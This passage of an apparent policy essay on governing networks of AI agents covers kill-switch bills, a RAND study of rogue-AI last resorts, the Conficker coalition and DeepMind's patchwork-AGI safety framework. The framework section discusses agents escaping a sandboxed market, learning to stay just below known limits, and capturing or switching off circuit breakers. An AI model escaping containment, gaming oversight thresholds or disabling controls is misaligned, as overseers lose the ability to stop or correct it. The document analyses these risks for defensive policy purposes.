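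A third bill, the Frontier Act from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the government step in earlier. It would allow the commerce secretary to suspend a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Unlike an order to withdraw a finished model, a suspension could prevent a release, but officials would have to recognise the danger before the model had done any harm.

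### Stopping an AI that has spread

All three bills rely on the developer still having access to the model. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer considered a much worse case, in which a hostile AI has already spread to computers around the world. He looked at three last resorts: disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the Earth, shutting down the internet worldwide, and releasing a specialised AI to fight the hostile one.

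None of these options is dependable. An electromagnetic pulse could destroy power grids and other equipment that people need to survive. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks with no central switch, so shutting it down would take the cooperation of many governments and companies. An AI built to hunt another AI might itself get out of control.

The study is a reason not to wait until an AI has spread. It applies much less to ordinary hybrid megasystems, whose agents mostly run on known companies' machines and do not resist being shut down.

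A single government can shut down the internet within its own borders. In January 2011 Egypt ordered its internet providers to disconnect, and almost the whole country was offline for about five days. The blackout also cut off businesses and families, and did not affect computers elsewhere.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

A government that bans an activity at home may only drive it abroad, as happened with Bitcoin mining in China in 2021. Bitcoin's miners are computers that compete to add entries to the currency's shared ledger and earn new coins for doing so. They have many owners and no central operator. That May, the Chinese government announced a crackdown, and several provinces closed mines or cut off their electricity.

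The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining power fell from 44% in May to zero in July. The whole network's power fell by 38% in June, but Bitcoin kept processing payments, though more slowly at first. Its software makes mining easier when fewer machines take part, and on 3 July it reduced the difficulty by 28%. The remaining miners then earned more coins for the same work, which encouraged others to join them.

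Some Chinese owners moved their machines abroad, and miners in other countries expanded. The American share of the network rose from 17% in April to 35% in August. By the end of the year, the network was as powerful as before the ban. Mining also reappeared in China, which had 22% of the total in September. The Cambridge researchers thought that some Chinese miners had probably never stopped and had used foreign internet connections to hide their location.

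The ban succeeded if its goal was to remove most of the visible mining from China, but it did not shrink Bitcoin for good. China had authority over almost half of the machines but could not stop the system for a day.

AI agents could move even more easily than miners in some respects. People can run an open-weight model in another country without shipping a machine there, and a developer with data centres in several countries can redirect its customers' requests. But large data centres take much longer to replace, so a country that closed many of them could reduce the world's supply of AI for some time.

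The more important difference is that Bitcoin was designed so that no miner is indispensable. China had many of the mining machines, but machines elsewhere did not depend on them. The United States has authority over the companies that provide most of the models American businesses pay for, and over the designer of most AI chips. A shutdown there would disrupt AI agents around the world far more than China's ban disrupted Bitcoin, although agents that run on downloaded models would keep working.

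### What holds governments back

Governments often know less about AI than the companies they regulate. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), an essay on AI and international law, reports that in 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by Stanford's AI Index. It calls government lawyers "hopelessly outgunned" when they apply competition and copyright law to technology companies. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments can easily pay for the expertise needed to oversee agents.

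The June directive illustrates the problem. The US government learned of the weakness in Fable's safeguards from another company's research, and Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic also claimed that rival models were just as capable. If officials could not quickly test that claim, they would have to either trust the company or order a shutdown that might achieve little.

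US officials still depend on companies' consent for much of their access to new models. A June 2026 presidential order asks developers to let the government examine their models up to 30 days before a wider release, but they may refuse. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external safety audits. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is also voluntary.

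Governments need less expertise to stop a model than to correct it. The Commerce Department did not need to understand Fable to have it withdrawn, but the government needed Anthropic's engineers to bring it back with better safeguards.

A government may also need the service it wants to restrict. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the US government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again before it lifted the remaining restrictions. Some of these organizations operate or defend critical infrastructure, so keeping the model from them could have made the country less secure. The Kill Switch Act would reduce this problem by letting the government require a developer to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of its model.

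Companies depend on governments too. Anthropic sells to federal agencies and was preparing to go public, and Bove notes that an open conflict with the administration could have got in the way. Even so, Politico reported that the company refused a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. It complied only after receiving a legal order, which suggests that formal powers matter even when both sides have reasons to cooperate.

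Governments have less power over foreign models. The US government can forbid American hosts to run a Chinese open-weight model, but it cannot order the Chinese developer to change it, and it would struggle to find private copies. The EU has more influence over foreign developers that want to sell in Europe. Using that influence may cause conflict with the United States, since Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

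### One government and the price of the medicine

What one government can do about the allergy medicine depends on where the companies are. Suppose the retailer, the marketplace, the card network and the developer of the buying agent's model are all American, and the supplier runs its selling agent on machines in Vietnam.

The United States could then regulate everyone in the trade except the supplier and the Chinese developer. With a suitable law, it could require the marketplace to hide offers above $11, limit the size of the retailer's orders, or make the card network review its declined payments to the second supplier. It could not rewrite the selling agent's instructions, but it could keep the supplier from selling to Americans. This authority covers most of the system and is enough to end the price rise in the United States.

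The US government would first have to find the cause and establish its right to act. If that took six months, the price would reach $15 long before the government could act.

Vietnam has authority over only one of the companies, the supplier, but the supplier sets the price. Vietnam could order it to charge $12 but has little reason to give up export income to benefit American patients. China could give orders to the developer of the selling agent's model, but the developer cannot change the copy on the supplier's machines.

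If the patients lived in a small country where none of these companies had an office, its government could still ban sales above $11 and tell local banks to block payments that broke the rule. The supplier could lower its price or leave. Leaving would be expensive for the supplier only if enough of the medicine's buyers lived there, and if it left, patients might have to go without.

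## Whether several parties together can do what one cannot

A small country that cannot force the supplier to lower its price might succeed with help from its neighbours. If ten such countries all banned sales above $11, the supplier would lose a much larger market by leaving. The ten countries together might then control the price, though Schneider's claim would still be true because it is about single parties.

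To control a hybrid megasystem in this way, enough owners and governments would have to want to coordinate their actions and then do so.

### Polycentric governance

In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described American metropolitan areas, where many independent towns and agencies provided water, policing and other services, as "polycentric". Reformers called the arrangement chaotic and wanted to merge the agencies. The three researchers replied that independent authorities may form a working system if they compete, sign contracts, cooperate or have a way to resolve their disputes.

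In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, and her colleagues tested this idea by comparing large centralised police departments with smaller ones that served similar neighbourhoods. They found no case in which the large department did better overall. Metropolitan areas were more efficient when many departments dealt directly with the public but only a few ran radio communication and crime laboratories.

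This suggests that some tasks benefit from centralisation and others don't. For AI agents, many authorities might each supervise a particular market, while a few keep a common register of agents. But American police departments share state laws and courts, while the owners of a hybrid megasystem may not. Ostrom thought communities could govern themselves for long only within a wider system that offered several ways to resolve conflicts.

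### The coalition against the Conficker worm

In 2009, a coalition with members in many countries and no single leader fought the Conficker worm. The worm had been spreading since November 2008 and had infected millions of Windows computers. It joined them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that its unknown author could control remotely.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, explains how Conficker's author communicated with the infected machines. Every day the machines generated a list of 250 domain names and tried them in search of new instructions. The author had to register only one of those names to reach the machines, so the defenders had to block all 250 every day.

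At first a small company, Support Intelligence, registered the names largely at its own expense. By February 2009 it was working with Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers, the registries that manage endings such as .com and .info, and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain-name system. None of them could have done the whole job alone. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), written by a security specialist at ICANN, says that researchers worked out each day's list, the registries blocked the names, and ICANN put the researchers in contact with the registries.

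The author responded with a version that, from 1 April, would choose from 50,000 domain names a day, under the country endings of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to prepare. Most of the national registries agreed to help, China's quickly, but some wanted a court order first. On 1 April the group blocked every name, and nothing happened. But nearly a million machines had already switched to the new version, partly because the group had missed two names in March.

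Members of the coalition told the Rendon Group that their greatest success was keeping the botnet's author from controlling it, but they did not succeed completely. Machines with the new version could pass updates directly to one another, without any domain name. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a week after 1 April, the author used this route to install a fake antivirus program, which close to a million people eventually bought for $50 to $100. The author got around the coalition by using a channel it had not closed, much as the selling agent could take its best stock to a different site.

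The group also failed to clean the infected computers. Asghari and colleagues analysed the group's records for 62 countries and found that nearly a million machines still had the worm after six years. Several countries had set up national centres to help people remove such infections, but these had no visible effect on the speed of the clean-up. Blocking the names took the cooperation of about a hundred registries, whereas cleaning the machines depended on millions of owners, many of whom had not installed Microsoft's free repair.

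In May 2009 President Obama said that no single US agency had the "responsibility or authority to match the scope and scale of the challenge" of cybersecurity, and gave the response to the Conficker worm as an example. Schneider uses similar words about megasystems. Yet a mostly private group, with little help from the US government, had already limited what the worm could do.

Piscitello warns against counting on a similar effort next time. This one relied on volunteers, who might not be available for two emergencies at once, and the malware's author could always make the lists of domain names longer. Piscitello recommends adding formal arrangements to the voluntary ones. ICANN has since created a procedure that lets registries ask it to waive contract terms when they have to act against a threat.

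A coalition to restrain AI agents would face a further difficulty because companies make money from their agents, whereas no member of the Conficker group made money from the worm.

### General intelligence as a patchwork

Conficker was already spreading when the coalition formed. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead setting the rules for groups of agents before a danger appears. The paper, by researchers at Google DeepMind, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system able to perform any task that humans can routinely perform.

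Most safety research assumes that AGI will arrive as a single system. Tomašev and colleagues think it may first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents with complementary skills. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent might find the company's filings, another extract the figures, and a third write and run the code to analyse them, while a coordinating agent divides up the work and combines the results. None of these agents could produce the report alone. A network with enough such skills might be able to do the full range of human tasks without anyone having planned it or, at first, noticed.

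The researchers expected this mainly because a cheap specialist model is often good enough and the best general model costs too much for most jobs. They also pointed out that most models at the time could not reliably finish software tasks that take a person three hours. The strongest models now often finish tasks that take a person a day or more, so a single system may reach AGI first, though the cost argument still applies. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, also suggest that AGI may come from societies of agents.

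Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence:

- market design, which covers the rules, payments and barriers in the place where agents trade
- minimum safety standards for each agent, including a reliable way to interrupt it
- monitoring by software and by independent people who have the authority to intervene
- outside regulation, including liability, insurance and international standards.

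They expect every layer to fail sometimes. If each missed one dangerous event in ten, and the failures were unrelated, only one event in 10,000 would get past all four. But if the layers shared a weakness, for instance because the agents and their monitors ran on the same model, as many as one in ten could get past.

The market would be insulated from the open internet, banks and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information only through approved gateways, and people would check important actions before they took effect. The researchers acknowledge a "leakage problem": the agents are useful only if they can affect the outside world, but any opening could also let them escape.

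Circuit breakers in the market would respond in stages. A sudden burst of transactions might trigger higher fees or a speed limit for a few agents, while a greater danger might trigger a pause in all non-essential activity. The operators would keep some limits secret, because agents could learn to stay just below a known one. Agents would have to leave a deposit before taking on high-risk work, and they would lose it if they caused harm.

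Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch what passes between agents more easily than they can interpret a model's internal workings. That is plausible as long as the agents have to use the market, but much less so if their owners can take them elsewhere. The researchers see why owners might leave, since safety checks take time and computing power, and a careful agent may therefore lose business to a careless one. They suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, but admit that risks are often hard to estimate in advance. Much of the framework remains to be developed.

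### Why each firm waits for the others

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, illustrate the same difficulty with 100 fishing boats. A radio warning reports whales nearby, and 90 boats turn back. The other 10 carry on and come home with a catch. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time. They point out that agents have no harbourmaster, and no reputation or fines to keep them in line. They conclude that people should work as hard on the conditions in which agents meet as on the agents themselves.

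Such conditions can turn a firm's loss into a gain. Suppose ten firms run agents in the same market, and each can slow its agents down at a cost of 3. Each firm that does so makes the market safer, which is worth 1 to every firm, including itself. A firm that acts alone therefore loses 2. If all ten act, each gains 10 at a cost of 3, which leaves it 7 better off.

| Other firms that slow their agents | Result for a firm that also slows | Result for a firm that does not | Same, with a fine of 3 |
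|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 6 |

Without a fine, a firm does better by 2 if it leaves its agents at full speed, whatever the others do. Ten firms that each follow their own interest therefore all end up with 0, although they could all have had 7. This is a collective-action problem, because every firm can slow its agents and understands the effect, but none does so.

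Under a binding rule with a fine of 3, slowing down becomes the better choice by 1 in every row, and the firms reach 7 without trusting one another. Any fine above 2 would be enough if the regulator caught every offender. If it caught only half of them, the fine would have to be above 4. A deposit that a firm forfeits for breaking the rule would work the same way.

The rule doesn't have to cover every firm. If it binds seven and the other three are abroad, the seven each end up with 4 and the three with 7. This is unfair, but the seven are still better off than with no rule. Even a rule that bound only four firms would leave those four better off. The calculation leaves out customers who might move to the faster firms abroad. If losing them raised the cost of slowing down from 3 to more than 7, the seven firms would be worse off with the rule than without it.

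Firms could also do without a regulator by promising to slow down only if all ten do. A firm that refused would then get 0 instead of 7, so each would have a reason to sign. But a firm that later broke its promise in secret would get 9, so the others would need a way to check.

People do better than this calculation suggests when they can talk to each other. In laboratory experiments, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues found that anonymous people who could not communicate overused a common resource, and that letting them talk reduced the overuse. Competing companies are less free to talk. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that AI developers who exchange safety information directly may break competition law, so they need a government or another third party as an intermediary.

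### Whether anyone will act

An essay in Social Europe argues that these incentives can leave people without control of AI agents even if they have a kill switch. Companies compete for money and customers, and governments fear falling behind other countries, so they all have reasons to give agents more freedom, and nobody has enough reason to preserve collective control. A company lets an agent do a small task, then gives it more tools and longer to work, and eventually has other agents supervise it. Each step may be sensible, yet people end up with authority over a system they can no longer follow. In the essay's view, control also requires people to understand the system and change its direction.

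This objection is more convincing for slow harms than for sudden ones. Conficker was an obvious threat, and competitors worked nights and weekends to contain it. The price of the allergy medicine rises a little at a time, and a company that hands one more task to its agents faces no emergency.

Ben Rhodes, a former adviser to President Obama, calls the powerlessness of AI companies and the government "an illusion". In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Rhodes (2026) describes how the companies say that only the government can slow them down, the government leaves the pace to the market, and both say that the race with China prevents them from stopping. He argues that governments could require companies to test models for safety before release and to report worrying incidents. If governments will not do this, the companies could agree to pause or slow down considerably.

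Rhodes is right that these options exist, but the ten firms show why that isn't enough. A company that slows down alone may lose out, even if its leaders want everyone to slow down. The regulation he proposes addresses this problem better than the voluntary pause he proposes. Anthropic, for example, withdrew Fable only under a legal order. But that order applied to one company, and no government has yet imposed a common speed limit on rival companies' agents.

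### Identity and international agreement

A regulator cannot fine a firm without knowing whose agent broke the rule. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent in the market, including those created by other agents, to have an unforgeable cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner. This would stop an owner from escaping a ban by sending in the same agent under a new name.

Companies have made more progress on connecting agents than on identifying them. The Model Context Protocol already links agents to many thousands of tools, but in August 2026 the Gradient Institute was still recommending a shared way to identify agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if connecting agents becomes very cheap and easy, the network may grow faster than its safeguards.

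Rules also have to apply across borders. The researchers want common minimum standards, so that no country becomes a safe haven for dangerous agents, and some way to verify that governments keep their commitments. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement could cover most of the leading developers.

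The compact is still a proposal. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British law. But those principles would change the ten firms' choices only if governments turned them into domestic rules with penalties, or made access to their markets depend on following them.

### Whether one party should have control

A single owner of all ten firms would have no collective-action problem. It would slow every agent down, because it would pay the whole cost of 30 and collect the whole benefit of 100. This is an argument for putting one company or government in charge of a megasystem.

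Schneider worries that a state could use a "leashed" system to watch every citizen, which is a reason to resist the temptation. *All Watched Over* (2026) raises a similar concern about very capable AI in general, that the most expensive systems may leave power with the few parties that can afford them, or with the AI itself. The essay describes this as a possible "default path", but not an inevitable one.

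The DeepMind framework is exposed to this danger too, because somebody has to run its register of agents and its circuit breakers. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a powerful group, or the patchwork AGI itself, might capture these systems and switch them off or use them as weapons.

Ball thinks absolute control over all AI development cannot be achieved, and he questions whether anybody should have it. He distinguishes control from governance, which sets rules and gives people reasons to follow them. Under his plan, a government would license several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that chose to take part would get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Competition between the bodies might produce better methods, but it could also tempt them to relax their standards to attract developers, so Ball includes safeguards against that.

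In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) propose that AI systems check one another. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might review the risk assessments of another branch of government. They argue that officials with spreadsheets will not catch trading systems that collude at high speed. They sum up the arrangement as "Power must check power" and compare it to the separation of powers in the US constitution.

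If such auditors ran on the same model as the systems they inspected, they might miss the same faults. Still, the arrangement would not rely on one controller's good intentions and judgement.

Dividing power can also reduce mistakes. Suppose an authority that can order agents to pause overlooks 20% of real dangers and wrongly orders a pause in 5% of harmless cases. Now suppose there are three such authorities, whose errors are unrelated. If any one of them can order a pause, they overlook only 0.8% of the dangers but interrupt about 14% of the harmless cases. If two have to agree, they overlook about 10% of the dangers and interrupt about 0.7% of the harmless cases, which is better than the single authority on both counts.

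But reaching agreement takes time. Piscitello points out that even a day's wait for a court order could spoil the response to Conficker, because the list of domain names changed daily. As a compromise, any one of the three authorities could order a short pause, but a longer one would need a second authority's approval. For agents that run an electricity grid, even a short pause might need approval from two authorities.
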